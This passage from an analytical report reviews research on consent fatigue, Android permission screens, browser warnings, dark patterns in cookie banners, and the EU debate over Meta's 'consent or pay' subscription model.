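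Rothchild's work makes clear that such a box could tell a user that a website shares her data, but nobody involved could tell her what will come of it. Data brokers buy the personal information a website collects, combine it with records from many other sources, and sell the results. The website's operator does not know who will end up using the data or for what.

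## How people respond to repeated requests: consent dialogs and Android permissions

A standard warning box might catch people's attention at first. But if every website had to show one, people would see it many times a day, and evidence from other kinds of requests suggests they would soon stop looking. People who face too many consent requests pay less attention to each one and answer less carefully. Researchers call this consent fatigue.

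### Why attention falls

Part of the explanation is habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. People who move next to a railway line notice every train in the first week and few after a month, without deciding to ignore them. The reader in Lyon who clicked away the newspaper's banner had probably seen several others that morning.

The habit carries over to new requests that look like the old ones. A box with a paragraph of small print and two buttons resembles hundreds of earlier boxes, so the user answers it the same way. Psychologists call this heuristic processing, which means applying a rule of thumb, such as "these boxes go away if I click yes", without considering what the box says.

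Ignoring a request can also be a sensible decision. Suppose a user takes ten seconds to look at a request carefully, which costs her 1.2 cents at McDonald and Cranor's value of $4.48 an hour for leisure time. If one request in 1,000 contains something that would change her answer, looking at all of them is worthwhile only if catching that one saves her more than about $12. She doesn't know the real proportion, so she has to judge from experience, which is a poor guide because people who agree to tracking rarely see any consequence. Each click seems harmless whether or not it was, and another careful look seems less and less worthwhile.

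Companies have little reason to ask less often, because most of the harm from excessive requests falls on others. *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, a paper on security prompts, treats human attention as a scarce resource and argues that every false alarm or unnecessary request leaves less of it for everyone else who needs it. A recipe site that asks about trivial cookies makes its visitors slightly less likely to read a health app's request to share their medical records.

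Fatigue is easy to confuse with ignorance and resignation because all three lead people to click quickly. An ignorant user doesn't know that the dialog offers a choice, or doesn't understand its wording. A resigned user understands the request and dislikes it, but agrees because she thinks refusing is pointless or would mean losing the service. Clearer wording may help the ignorant user, but it does little for the other two. A tired user no longer reads the requests and needs to see fewer of them, while a resigned user needs a real way to refuse.

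A low reading rate is therefore not enough to show that fatigue is the cause. To show that, a study has to compare people's attention after few requests with their attention after many, and most of the evidence is less direct.

### A consent dialog that looked like a licence

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept*, tested the effect of resemblance on about 80,000 users of AN.ON/JonDonym, a tool for browsing the web anonymously. Each user saw a consent dialog of around 200 words. WIK's *Personal Data and Privacy*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the three features that varied at random:

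- The heading was either a polite request for help or neutral.
- The buttons were labelled either "I accept" and "I decline", as in a typical software licence, or "I take part" and "I do not take part".
- The preselected button was the one for consent or the one for refusal, or there was none.

This gives twelve versions. The experiment collected 81,920 responses, or roughly 6,800 per version if the software spread them evenly.

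Users consented significantly more often when the buttons resembled those of a licence agreement than when the wording made clear that taking part was voluntary. Preselecting consent could also raise the rate. The polite heading lowered it slightly, although research in social psychology had found that polite requests make people more willing to agree. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness had a small positive effect, but that fewer people agreed automatically because the polite version looked less like a licence agreement, and that this outweighed it. They used response times, and whether people opened the online help, to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones.

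"Trained to Accept?" concludes that people seem to have become habituated to dialogs that leave them no real choice, "presumably" because of software licences. The experiment measured the effect of a dialog's resemblance to a licence well, with random assignment and a very large sample. But it did not vary how many licences people had seen before, so the habituation is an inference. The words "I accept" may also have made some users think they had to agree in order to use the tool, in which case they were misinformed about their options rather than habituated. Either way, the result casts doubt on whether the consent was valid, because people agreed less often when the dialog told them more plainly that they could refuse. These were also users of a privacy tool, who presumably cared more than most about what they agreed to.

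### Android's permission screens

Android permissions are a test of much shorter notices. In 2011 Google did not review apps before they appeared in its Android store, and relied on users to judge them instead. Before each installation, Android showed a list of the resources the app wanted, such as the camera, contacts or internet access, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements in apps and observed 25 others in a coffee shop. The interviewers did not reveal that they were security researchers. They asked each participant to find and install a coupon app on their own phone while talking through their choices. After the permissions page, they asked the participant to describe what had been on it. They excluded one person who had never installed an app without help,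 leaving 24.

| Attention to the permission list | Participants (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Looked at it during the installation | 4 (17%) |
| Did not look, but knew that it existed | 10 (42%) |
| Did not know that it existed | 10 (42%) |

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Among the 42 people whose answers to standard questions put them in the group most concerned about privacy, 40.5% said they had.

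The interviews show fatigue, ignorance and the effect of boilerplate. Of the ten people who knew about the permission list but did not look at it, three volunteered that they used to read it, and one said, "I just stopped doing that." Felt and colleagues suggest that warning fatigue may be the reason, since about 90% of apps showed such a list. Another participant had once worried about apps that asked for her location, but gradually lost her concern because so many of them did. Fatigue with the list can't explain the behavior of the ten people who had never noticed it. Two of them knew that the page asked for some kind of agreement, but had never read it because they took it for legal terms of use.

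Only three of the 24 people said they had once paid more attention, and they were relying on memory. The interviewers did not ask everyone about this, so the true share may be higher. The study gives much stronger evidence that people don't understand permissions. Of 302 survey respondents, 8 correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers were at least partly right. But when the interviewers asked people whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, 9 of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing.

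The screen caused some of the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew what it did. Felt and colleagues argue that such headings probably also reduce attention, because people have little reason to read the list if every app seems to request dangerous permissions.

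Five of the 25 participants sometimes looked at permissions and understood them fairly well. In principle they could protect others by writing reviews, since all but three participants mentioned reviews while choosing an app. But only two of the five had ever cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions.

The length of permission screens cannot explain why so few people looked at them. *No Time At All*, by Clark, Sarode and Lindqvist, estimates the cost of reading these screens much as McDonald and Cranor did for privacy policies. WIK cites an estimate by Sarode that reading the short version of the screen for every app a person installs in a year would cost $3 of leisure time, compared with $743 for privacy policies in the 2008 estimate.

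### From one list to many questions

Android's designers worried about fatigue from the start, so they listed all of an app's permissions on one screen before installation. Felt and colleagues quote their reasoning that "over-prompting the user causes the user to start saying 'OK' to any dialog". Most people dismissed the list anyway, and at installation they had no way to tell whether an app would use the camera to scan a receipt or for something else.

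Android 6, released in 2015, introduced run-time requests. An app now asks for access to a sensitive resource when it first needs it, and the user answers each request separately. She can refuse to share her location and still use the app, whereas under the old screen, refusing one permission meant giving up the app. The EDPB uses a similar choice, involving a photo editor, as an example of consent that is not free. Android also began to grant permissions it considers low-risk, such as internet access, without asking. Felt and colleagues had recommended dropping low-risk warnings, arguing that they teach people to see all warnings as unimportant.

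They had advised against separate choices, though, until people understood permissions better, citing many studies in which users clicked through dialogs that interrupted a task. Run-time requests improve the timing and make refusal easier, but they also interrupt more often. The same trade-off applies to AI agents that ask for approval as they work. Since Android 11 (2020), an app can no longer repeat a permission request that the user has refused twice.

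The new system also let researchers see individual refusals. Cao (2020) recruited 1,780 people in ten countries to install an app that surveyed them and recorded which permission requests they granted or denied over 30 days. Cao examined whether people's decisions depend on which permissions they expect an app to request, which would suggest that they are not simply tapping "allow".

### Warnings that people heed

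Browser security warnings show that an interruption can work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013, using data from users who had agreed to share it. The warnings filled the whole page, and users could leave or continue to the site. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that trick people into giving away passwords. An SSL warning appears when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. The table shows how often users continued.

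| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The exception, an SSL warning, is consistent with the idea that false alarms make people pay less attention to warnings. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always right, whereas an earlier study had found that 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning because of configuration errors.

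The difference between the browsers is harder to interpret. Firefox saved a user's decision to continue to a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Chrome's users may have grown more tired of the warnings, but repeat visits also inflate Chrome's rate. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. That person continues past 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite behaving identically. Chrome also blocked some important sites, so its users never had the chance to heed a warning there. The blocking might account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

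Chrome showed different SSL warnings depending on what was wrong with a site's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. Users dismissed the most common type fastest and continued past it most often.

| Problem with the certificate | Share of Chrome's SSL warnings | Users who continued | Time within which users dismissed about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
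| Made out to a different site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue. The pattern is suggestive, but it covers only three types of certificate error, and they differ in more than frequency. A certificate that has just expired, for example, interrupts someone on a site that worked the week before, so the warning may be more surprising. The data were also aggregated across users, so they cannot show whether any one person became less careful over time.

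Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, came closer to measuring the effect of repetition. They designed "attractors", changes to a dialog that draw attention to its most important information. Some were purely visual, and others briefly prevented the user from proceeding. In one experiment, participants first saw a series of dialogs with a field that contained nothing useful, and then critical information appeared in that field. Participants whose dialogs had delayed them were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw ordinary dialogs. At least in an experiment, design can restore some of the attention that repetition removes.

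Laboratory experiments are biased because people take more risks in them than in daily life, according to *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, a thesis on habituation. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, 46% of participants said they clicked through a warning because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

These results apply only partly to consent. In the study, Chrome browsers that showed any SSL warnings averaged fewer than four in about five weeks, while a European may see that many cookie banners in a morning. Browser makers also want people to stop at their warnings, whereas websites that depend on advertising want visitors to click "Accept".

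### Annoyance and inattention

Surveys show that people dislike cookie banners. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, in which 76% found the banners annoying and three-quarters did not understand them. Annoyance is not a measure of fatigue, because an annoyed person may still read carefully. People's accounts of their own behaviour are not conclusive either. In the same survey, 24% said they accept all cookies, 21% said they reject them all, and 33% said they customise their choices. But a 2023 analysis by a web-analytics company, which was not peer-reviewed, found that only 0.4% of visitors opened the detailed settings. The survey respondents and the website visitors are different groups, but probably not different enough to explain that gap.

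Bećirović and colleagues rewrote banner texts from 200 websites in plain language, which lowered the reading level from that of a college graduate to that of a twelve-year-old, as measured by readability formulas. That could help people who don't understand the banners, if they still read them.

In the 2023 analysis, 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted all cookies and 5.3% rejected them all. Under European law the 68% had not consented, so fatigue doesn't always lead to a yes. But if a banner covers the page until the visitor answers, a tired visitor will probably click whichever button is easiest to find.

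## Cookie banners: how design changes the answer

A website that sells advertising usually earns more from visitors it can track. It designs or buys the banner that asks for their permission, so it can decide which button a hurried visitor finds first. Researchers have catalogued the banners on websites and tested different layouts on comparable groups of people to measure how much the layout changes their answers.

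### What counts as a dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a user interface designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Researchers on cookie banners often cite a definition from Colin Gray and colleagues (2018), who apply the term to cases in which designers use their knowledge of human behaviour and of what users want "to implement deceptive functionality that is not in the user's best interest". Soe, Teixeira Santos and Slavkovik (2022) point out in *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* that deception implies intent, which an outsider can seldom prove. California's privacy law avoids this problem by prohibiting designs with a "substantial effect" of subverting or impairing a consumer's choice to opt out, and experiments can measure such effects.

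Four dark patterns matter most in banners:

- *No refusal on the first page.* The banner offers "Accept all" and "Manage options", and anyone who wants to refuse has to open a second page. Gray and colleagues call this obstruction.
- *A highlighted accept button.* "Accept" appears in a bright colour, while the refusal is grey or looks like an ordinary link.
- *Pre-ticked boxes.* The banner lists several uses of data with every box already ticked, so a visitor who simply presses "Submit" agrees to all of them.
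- *Nagging.* The site keeps putting the same question to someone who has already refused.

Gray's scheme also includes sneaking, which means hiding or delaying information the user would want, and forced action, such as requiring people to accept tracking before they can use a site.

Ordinary persuasion gives people a reason that they can weigh and reject. A newspaper's banner might explain that advertising pays its reporters and ask readers to allow it. A grey refusal button gives no reason, and it works best on people who aren't thinking about the question. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) uses a test from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which manipulation is objectionable if the manipulator's goals are self-interested and if it subverts the other person's capacity to deliberate. The newspaper's appeal is self-interested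 but leaves readers able to deliberate, while a grey refusal button arguably meets both conditions.

In practice, dark patterns in cookie banners are hard to classify. *Circumvention by design* (2020) describes 300 consent notices that Soe and colleagues collected by hand from news websites, and proposes eight narrower types of dark pattern for banners alone. They report that reviewers struggled to agree on which pattern a given banner contained.

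Dark patterns also appear outside cookie banners. The FTC has penalised Amazon and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, for interfaces that led customers into accidental purchases or made it hard to cancel a subscription. In an experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz told participants that they had been automatically signed up for a costly identity theft protection service. People can see money leaving their account, but few notice what they lose through cookies. Graßl and colleagues therefore doubt that results from that setting carry over easily to others.

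### The banners on 680 British websites

In September 2019, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, sent a program to the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom, where the GDPR then applied. It looked for banners from the five largest consent management platforms, the companies whose software shows banners for websites and records the answers. The program could read the banners of 680 sites, and Nouwens and colleagues checked each against three conditions drawn from European law:

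- The visitor consents by a clear act, such as clicking a button.
- Rejecting everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything.
- No optional box is ticked in advance.

Only 80 sites, or 11.8%, met all three conditions. Almost a third (32.5%) treated something other than an answer as consent, most often just visiting the site. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and 12.6% had one as easy to reach as the accept button. More than half (56.2%) had boxes already ticked.

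This check applied the most lenient reading of the law that a program could. It ignored colours, button size and wording, so a stricter check could only lower the share of these sites that pass. But the sample covers one set of suppliers and leaves out websites that built their own banners.

Results varied widely by platform. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used Quantcast, whose banners never relied on implied consent. None of the 83 sites with Crownpeak's banners passed. Nouwens and colleagues could not tell whether the websites or the platforms were more to blame, since four of the five platforms had at least a couple of customers who met the conditions. But some of the platforms' set-up tools let a website choose implied consent even after it had asked the software to detect visitors from the EU. Regulators might therefore get further by acting against five platforms than against hundreds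 of websites.

The banners also informed visitors poorly. Among the sites that listed the companies receiving data, the median list had 315 names. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or 32 minutes of reading, not counting any privacy policies.

### Forty people and eight designs

Nouwens and colleagues then tested whether these designs affect people's answers. They recruited people living in the United States, where real banners were less likely to interfere, and had them install a browser extension that showed a consent pop-up on every fourth new address they visited in their normal browsing. Each person saw eight designs four times each, and the researchers asked them to answer according to their own preferences. Of the 48 people who finished, the researchers removed eight who said the study had influenced their answers, for instance because they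 wanted to supply more data.

The analysis compared each person's answers under one design with their answers under another, which prevents a few people who always accept from distorting the comparison.

| Change to the first page | Change in the share who clicked "Accept all" |
|---|---|
| Remove "Reject all" from a pop-up that blocks the page | +22.0 points |
| Remove "Reject all" from a banner that does not block the page | +23.1 points |
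| Add a list of purposes to the accept and reject buttons | −8.8 points |
| Add a list of companies | −20.0 points |
| Add both lists | −11.9 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 14.9 to 29.0 points. The calculation seems to treat repeated answers from the same person as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

People were more likely to answer a pop-up that blocked the page, but blocking the page made no difference to the answers they gave. Participants closed the page without touching the request 106 times when it was a banner and 28 times when it blocked the page. When the design lets them, some people evidently prefer to ignore the request rather than accept or reject it.

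The effect of listing purposes and companies is harder to interpret. The lists may have made people realise how widely their data would travel. But Nouwens and colleagues took company names from real websites and deliberately included foreign firms and strings of gibberish, and a name like "s_vi_bikx7Becalgbkjkxx" could alarm people without informing them. Listing companies and purposes together also lowered acceptance less than listing companies alone, which is odd if people were responding to the information.

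Participants rarely used the detailed controls to choose particular purposes or companies, doing so in 17 of 1,280 recorded answers. They went beyond the first page in 6.9% of cases. When a list needed scrolling, they ignored it about two-thirds of the time. So their consent was almost never specific to a purpose, even when the design allowed it.

At the end, participants saw a chart of their own answers and rated how well it matched their ideal settings. Nouwens and colleagues count 25 people whose behaviour did not match, but 11 of them "somewhat agreed" that it did, three were neutral, and 11 disagreed to some degree. Some of those who explained the gap blamed the design, and others had feared that the website would not work if they refused.

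The participants were mostly students or recent graduates, with a mean age of 26, and many came through a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues think such people should be better than average at handling consent requests, which would make the result a best case. That is plausible, though people who have lived with banners for years might also have learned where websites hide the option to refuse.

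### Nearly 83,000 visitors to a German website

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, had a far larger sample because a German e-commerce site let them vary its banner between November 2018 and March 2019. The 82,890 visitors did not know they were in a study until a survey invitation appeared, either after they answered the banner or after 30 seconds. Visitors who declined cookies did not get them.

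The first experiment tested the same banner in different positions. In the bottom-left corner, where it covered text that people wanted to read, 37.1% of visitors responded to it, compared with 2.9% for a bar along the top. Utz and colleagues recommend such positions because they prompt more decisions, but visitors who respond to uncover a product review may not be deciding carefully.

A second experiment compared nine banners, each seen by about 4,000 people. When "OK" was the only option, making the button stand out raised the share of visitors who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8% on phones and from 21.1% to 26.9% on computers.

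Pre-ticked boxes had a much larger effect. Around 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything when every box was ticked in advance, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. Utz and colleagues also report a wider gap, 83.55% against 0.16%, which Nouwens and colleagues repeat. Those figures cover only people who used a banner with categories and either accepted or declined everything. The 0.16% represents two of the 1,239 such people who saw empty boxes.

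Most of these people probably pressed "Submit" without changing anything. If so, neither number measures their views about cookies, because the website recorded its own default settings as their answers.

Utz and colleagues compared their results with records from Cookiebot, a consent platform, covering about three million answers on 2,000 websites. Consent rates were 98.84% when the boxes were already ticked and 5.59% when they were empty. Cookiebot's customers chose their own settings, so this was not an experiment, and websites that tick boxes in advance may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern is not limited to one German site.

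On the same website, visitors who saw equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons accepted more often than they declined, while those who saw a list of four empty boxes almost never accepted everything. Neither layout uses a dark pattern, yet the results suggest opposite conclusions about what most people want. The difference could come from effort, since ticking four boxes takes longer than pressing one button, or from people reconsidering when they see how their data would be used.

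Some visitors misunderstood what refusing would do. Of 94 people who described in the survey what they thought happens after clicking "Decline", 28 expected to lose access to the website and 12 expected it to behave as if they had accepted. Four said they could still use the site. Fewer than one in 200 of the people invited took part, so these proportions may not hold for visitors in general.

### Changing the words

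The third experiment on the German website changed the text but not the buttons. Visitors read either that the site "uses cookies" or that it "collects your data", with or without a link to the privacy policy. The wording had a small effect, and the link had no significant effect on how many people responded.

Bećirović and colleagues based their plain-language banners on the "user-friendly" descriptions that the European advertising industry supplies for the eleven standard purposes in its consent system. Those descriptions turned out to be hard to read. Rewriting could not restore information that the original banner had left out, and banners leave out a lot. In a sample of 1,000 notices that Utz and colleagues took from popular European websites in 2018, 45.5% gave only a generic purpose, such as improving the user's experience, and 16.9% gave none.

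The German experiment varied only a few words, so it can't rule out a larger effect from rewriting the whole banner. But it gives little reason to expect that many people would answer differently if the buttons stayed the same.

### Turning the design around

Graßl and colleagues asked what happens when the same techniques favour privacy, and called such designs "bright patterns". They showed British participants eight invented news websites and said the study was about first impressions of the sites. Each site opened with a consent request that used a different combination of three features: a preselected option, a coloured button and an extra page before one of the choices. Each feature could be present or absent, so the eight sites covered every combination.

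In the first experiment, with 228 people, the design features favoured agreement. Participants agreed 93.8% of the time, but these dark patterns had no clear effect. Only 4% of participants changed their answer from one website to another.

The second experiment, with 255 people, reversed the features to favour refusal. Agreement fell to 53.2%, and 36.1% of participants changed their answer at least once. Preselecting "Do not agree" doubled the odds of refusal, and putting "Agree" on a second page multiplied them by about two and a half. Colour made no notable difference.

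Almost everybody in the first experiment agreed even to a plain request, so dark patterns could hardly raise the rate, and the result doesn't show that they don't work. Graßl and colleagues suspect that years of real banners, many of which offered no way to refuse, had trained people to click "Agree" even on banners without dark patterns. That is consistent with the loss of attention through repetition seen with other dialogs, but the experiment did not vary people's past exposure to banners, so it can't confirm the explanation. The layout was also flawed because "Agree" sat closer to the "Continue" button, which may have increased agreement in both experiments.

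Participants also felt slightly more in control when one choice was behind "Manage options", whichever choice it was. The label may have suggested control even though the design made that choice harder to reach. So users' reports that they feel in control of their data would be poor evidence that a banner is fair.

When Graßl and colleagues asked participants afterward what they had chosen on each website, 2.6% of the answers were wrong in the first experiment and 15.3% in the second. This is partly because people who always agree have little to remember. But it also means that bright patterns produced refusals, and perhaps some agreements, that participants could not recall a few minutes later.

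### What experiments on invented banners can miss

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, doubt that such experiments are a good way to identify manipulative designs. Many have small samples. Their participants may accept out of habit, or be more willing to accept because they trust researchers to protect their data. Finally, an experiment tests one blue button against one grey one, while real banners vary in colour, size, text and placement at once.

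Grossman and colleagues instead studied banners without involving users. They visited 2,579 websites in December 2024 and used a computer-vision model to estimate which parts of each banner draw the eye. On 38% of the banners they judged fully compliant with the law, the design drew attention to the accept button. If they had looked only for highlighted buttons, as earlier surveys did, they would have found 27%. (The section on what happens after the click covers how many banners comply.) The method can cover a wide variety of real designs, but it estimates where people are likely to look, not what they do next.

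Farronato, Fradkin and Lin answer more of these objections in *Designing Consent* (2025). They recruited 563 Americans to use a browser extension that replaced a website's own banner or added one where there was none. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension picked one of six layouts at random for each new website and, where it could, passed the person's answer on to the site. Refusing or accepting therefore had real consequences, as on the German website, but across thousands of sites instead of one.

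The comparison layout listed "Cookie settings", "Accept all" and "Reject all" in the same style, with a cross for closing the banner. During everyday browsing, 61% of people accepted everything, 14% rejected everything and 22% closed the banner. The table gives the change from those rates, in percentage points.

| Layout | Accept all | Reject all | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" only in the settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
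| "Accept all" only in the settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept all" listed first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept all" listed first, other options grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject all" listed first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Moving an option to another page affected people's choices far more than changing its colour or order. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on the comparison banner. The extra click into the settings added at least 50% to that time, and this delay of about four seconds cut refusals by two-thirds.

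Acceptance rose by much less than the 22 to 23 points that Nouwens and colleagues found. On the assigned websites, where people probably paid more attention, it rose by 8.3 points. In this study, people could also dismiss the banner with a cross, and some who would have refused chose only certain types of cookie instead. I think the two results are consistent, since both studies found that hiding the option to refuse reduces refusals. But the larger study is the better guide to the size of the effect for ordinary Americans, and it suggests that 22 points is too high.

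The colour result also helps interpret Grossman's 38%. If greying out the other options shifts acceptance by at most three points, attention-grabbing buttons on otherwise fair banners do less harm than a missing "Reject" button. But even a small shift adds up across millions of visitors, and Farronato and colleagues tested only one colour scheme.

Some of the objections remain, because participants knew they were in a study about consent, were paid, and brought their existing habits. Farronato and colleagues cite two earlier laboratory studies without steering, in which 77% and 83% of people accepted everything (the 83% is from Bielova and colleagues, 2024). The lower rate in real browsing fits Grossman's suspicion that people are more relaxed about their data in a laboratory, although the studies also differ in who took part.

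None of the four experiments tested nagging, where a website keeps asking a person who has already said no. Farronato and colleagues showed banners at most every ten minutes to half of the participants and at most every hour to the rest, and found no significant difference in their choices. But these banners were on new websites.

### What a click can prove

These experiments make it possible to estimate how many answers belong to the layout. Suppose that a share *a* of visitors accept under one layout, and a larger share *b* of similar visitors accept under another. Then at least *b* − *a* of the visitors would accept under the second layout but not the first. As a fraction of everyone who accepts under the second layout, that is

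minimum share due to layout = (*b* − *a*) / *b*

The same formula works for refusals. It gives a minimum because some people may move in the opposite direction and cancel others out.

| Answer and layout | Rate without the push | Rate with it | Minimum share due to layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting when "Reject all" is only in the settings (Farronato and colleagues, everyday browsing) | 61% | 66% | 8% |
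| Refusing when "Accept all" is only in the settings (same study) | 14% | 23% | 38% |
| Accepting everything with pre-ticked boxes (Utz and colleagues, phones) | under 0.1% | about 30% | over 99% |

Nouwens and colleagues don't report the separate rates that the formula needs. But *b* cannot exceed 100%, so a rise of 22 percentage points means at least 22% of the acceptances depended on the button being missing.

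The second row shows a problem with countering dark patterns with bright ones, which steer people toward privacy. More than a third of the refusals under that design came from people who would have done something else if "Accept all" had been on the first page. A privacy group that cited the 23% as the true demand for privacy would be making the same mistake as an advertiser who cites pre-ticked boxes as proof that people like tracking, because both results reflect the designer's choice as well as the visitor's.

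A website's log records the same click from a visitor who would have accepted under any layout and from one who gave up looking for a way to refuse, so the website cannot tell them apart afterwards. The website has the burden of proving consent, and a click that depended on the layout is very weak evidence of it.

People's preferences may be steadier than this implies. Farronato and colleagues found that 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner rejects cookies, though American websites usually treat it as acceptance. After adjusting for what each person thought closing would do, the researchers estimate that 62% to 63% meant to accept and 30% meant to reject, both on assigned websites and in everyday browsing. This suggests that most Americans don't mind cookies, or don't mind them enough to refuse. The estimates are some of the best evidence of what people want, because the layout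 didn't obviously steer participants and the researchers accounted for their mistakes.

But the empty boxes on the German website were another layout that did not obviously steer anyone, and almost nobody ticked them all. In the American study, of the few people who chose among types of cookie, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functions, and 7% allowed those for selecting and delivering advertisements. An "Accept all" button combines these two uses into one choice, so it may overstate support for advertising cookies.

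Farronato and colleagues also estimate that the best banner for users would show all the options and treat closing it as acceptance. They value this design at $0.60 a week per user more than current American practice, and slightly more than the European norm, under which closing means refusal. They measure what is good for people by the choices people made in the experiment, corrected for their beliefs about what closing the banner does. They leave out the effects of one person's data on others, and they assume that people know enough about what happens to their data to judge the downsides of sharing it.

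European law treats silence differently, for a reason that does not depend on guessing what most people want. Its conditions for validity apply only to consent, because a company needs permission to track people, who don't need permission to be left alone. If a banner's layout produces a mistaken refusal, the visitor loses some convenience but can usually change her mind in the settings. Mistaken consent may send her browsing history to hundreds of companies, and changing the setting later won't necessarily get it back.

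## Paying to refuse: Meta's subscription model in Europe

When a banner hides the refusal option, refusing takes the visitor a few extra seconds. In November 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began requiring its European users to agree to advertising based on their personal data, pay a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements, or stop using the service. Regulators call this arrangement "consent or pay", and some news publishers used it too. It is a hard case for the condition that people must be able to refuse without undue disadvantage, because refusing meant either paying or losing touch with people on the network.

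### The 2023 ruling

The model grew out of a German dispute. Facebook collected data about its users from Meta's other services and from outside websites and apps, and linked it to their accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, treated this as an abuse of a dominant position. Meta challenged the authority, and the German court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how the GDPR applied.

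The Court's ruling of 4 July 2023 left Meta little room to justify this linking without consent. A social network can rely on its contract with users only if it could not provide the main service without the data. It can rely on legitimate interests only if it has told users what those interests are, uses no more data than strictly necessary, and does not override the users' interests.

The Court then held that a company's market dominance does not by itself invalidate users' consent. It is still "an important factor", because users may be unable to refuse without suffering for it, and because a dominant company can more easily impose conditions that the service does not need. Users must therefore be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the network, and the company must offer those who refuse, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without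 those uses. The Court also thought that users should be able to consent separately to the use of data from outside Facebook, and it placed the burden of proof on Meta. It left the German court to decide whether Facebook's users had consented freely.

The Court did not explain when a fee is necessary or what makes one appropriate. The English text suggests that a company must show that it needs the money. The French text uses "le cas échéant", which is closer to "where applicable" and is easier to satisfy.

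### The case for a fee and the case against

Meta initially charged €9.99 a month, or €12.99 on a phone, according to Barczentewicz in *Discussing the European Commission’s Meta (“pay or consent”) decision with Eric Seufert*. That is about €120 or €156 a year.

In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025), its reply to a later decision against it, Meta relies on the 2023 judgment. If the EU's highest court allows an appropriate fee, a company that charges one is doing what the Court described. Kuenzler, in *Meta’s peculiar acumen*, also reads the judgment as letting dominant social networks sell a paid version to people who reject data processing.

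The economic argument is that somebody has to pay for a free service. Advertisers pay more to target particular people, so a user who refuses tracking but keeps using the service costs the company part of that income. Newspapers have a stronger case than Meta, since they have reporters to pay and readers have long bought copies. Meta also claims, according to TecnoAndroid's *Meta introduce nuove opzioni per limitare i dati e gli annunci*, that campaigns on its platforms generate €213 billion of economic activity in the EU and support more than 1.4 million jobs. These figures cover all of Meta's advertising, so they do not show how much would be lost if some users saw advertisements chosen with less data.

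Critics object that data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* argues that "consent or pay" trades this right for money. On this view, a company cannot charge people to keep their other rights, and a fee protects only those who can afford it. A defender can answer that the fee pays for the service and that anyone who objects is free to leave.

People are freer to leave some services than others. The reader in Lyon could have found news of the rail strike on a dozen other sites. But suppose her daughter's football club arranges its matches in a Facebook group. If she leaves Facebook, she misses the messages, and she cannot move the group unless the other parents agree. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. She may also have years of photographs and contacts there that would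 be hard to take with her.

### The regulators' opinion

The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg data protection authorities asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to this choice on large platforms. In April 2024, the EDPB concluded in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) that, in most cases, a large platform cannot obtain valid consent if it offers only a choice between tracking and a fee.

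Their first argument concerns harm. A user who refuses and doesn't pay loses the service, which is a real detriment if she depends on it for news, work or friends. The EDPB gives parents' groups as one example. The second argument concerns unequal power. The GDPR's preamble rules out consent as a legal ground where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the company. The EDPB allows exceptions only if the company can prove that refusing has no adverse consequences at all. A company can have this much power without being dominant under competition law if its users feel they have no realistic alternative. The EDPB singles out services that gathered a large following while they were free and then began to charge, since many of their users joined without wanting or being able to pay.

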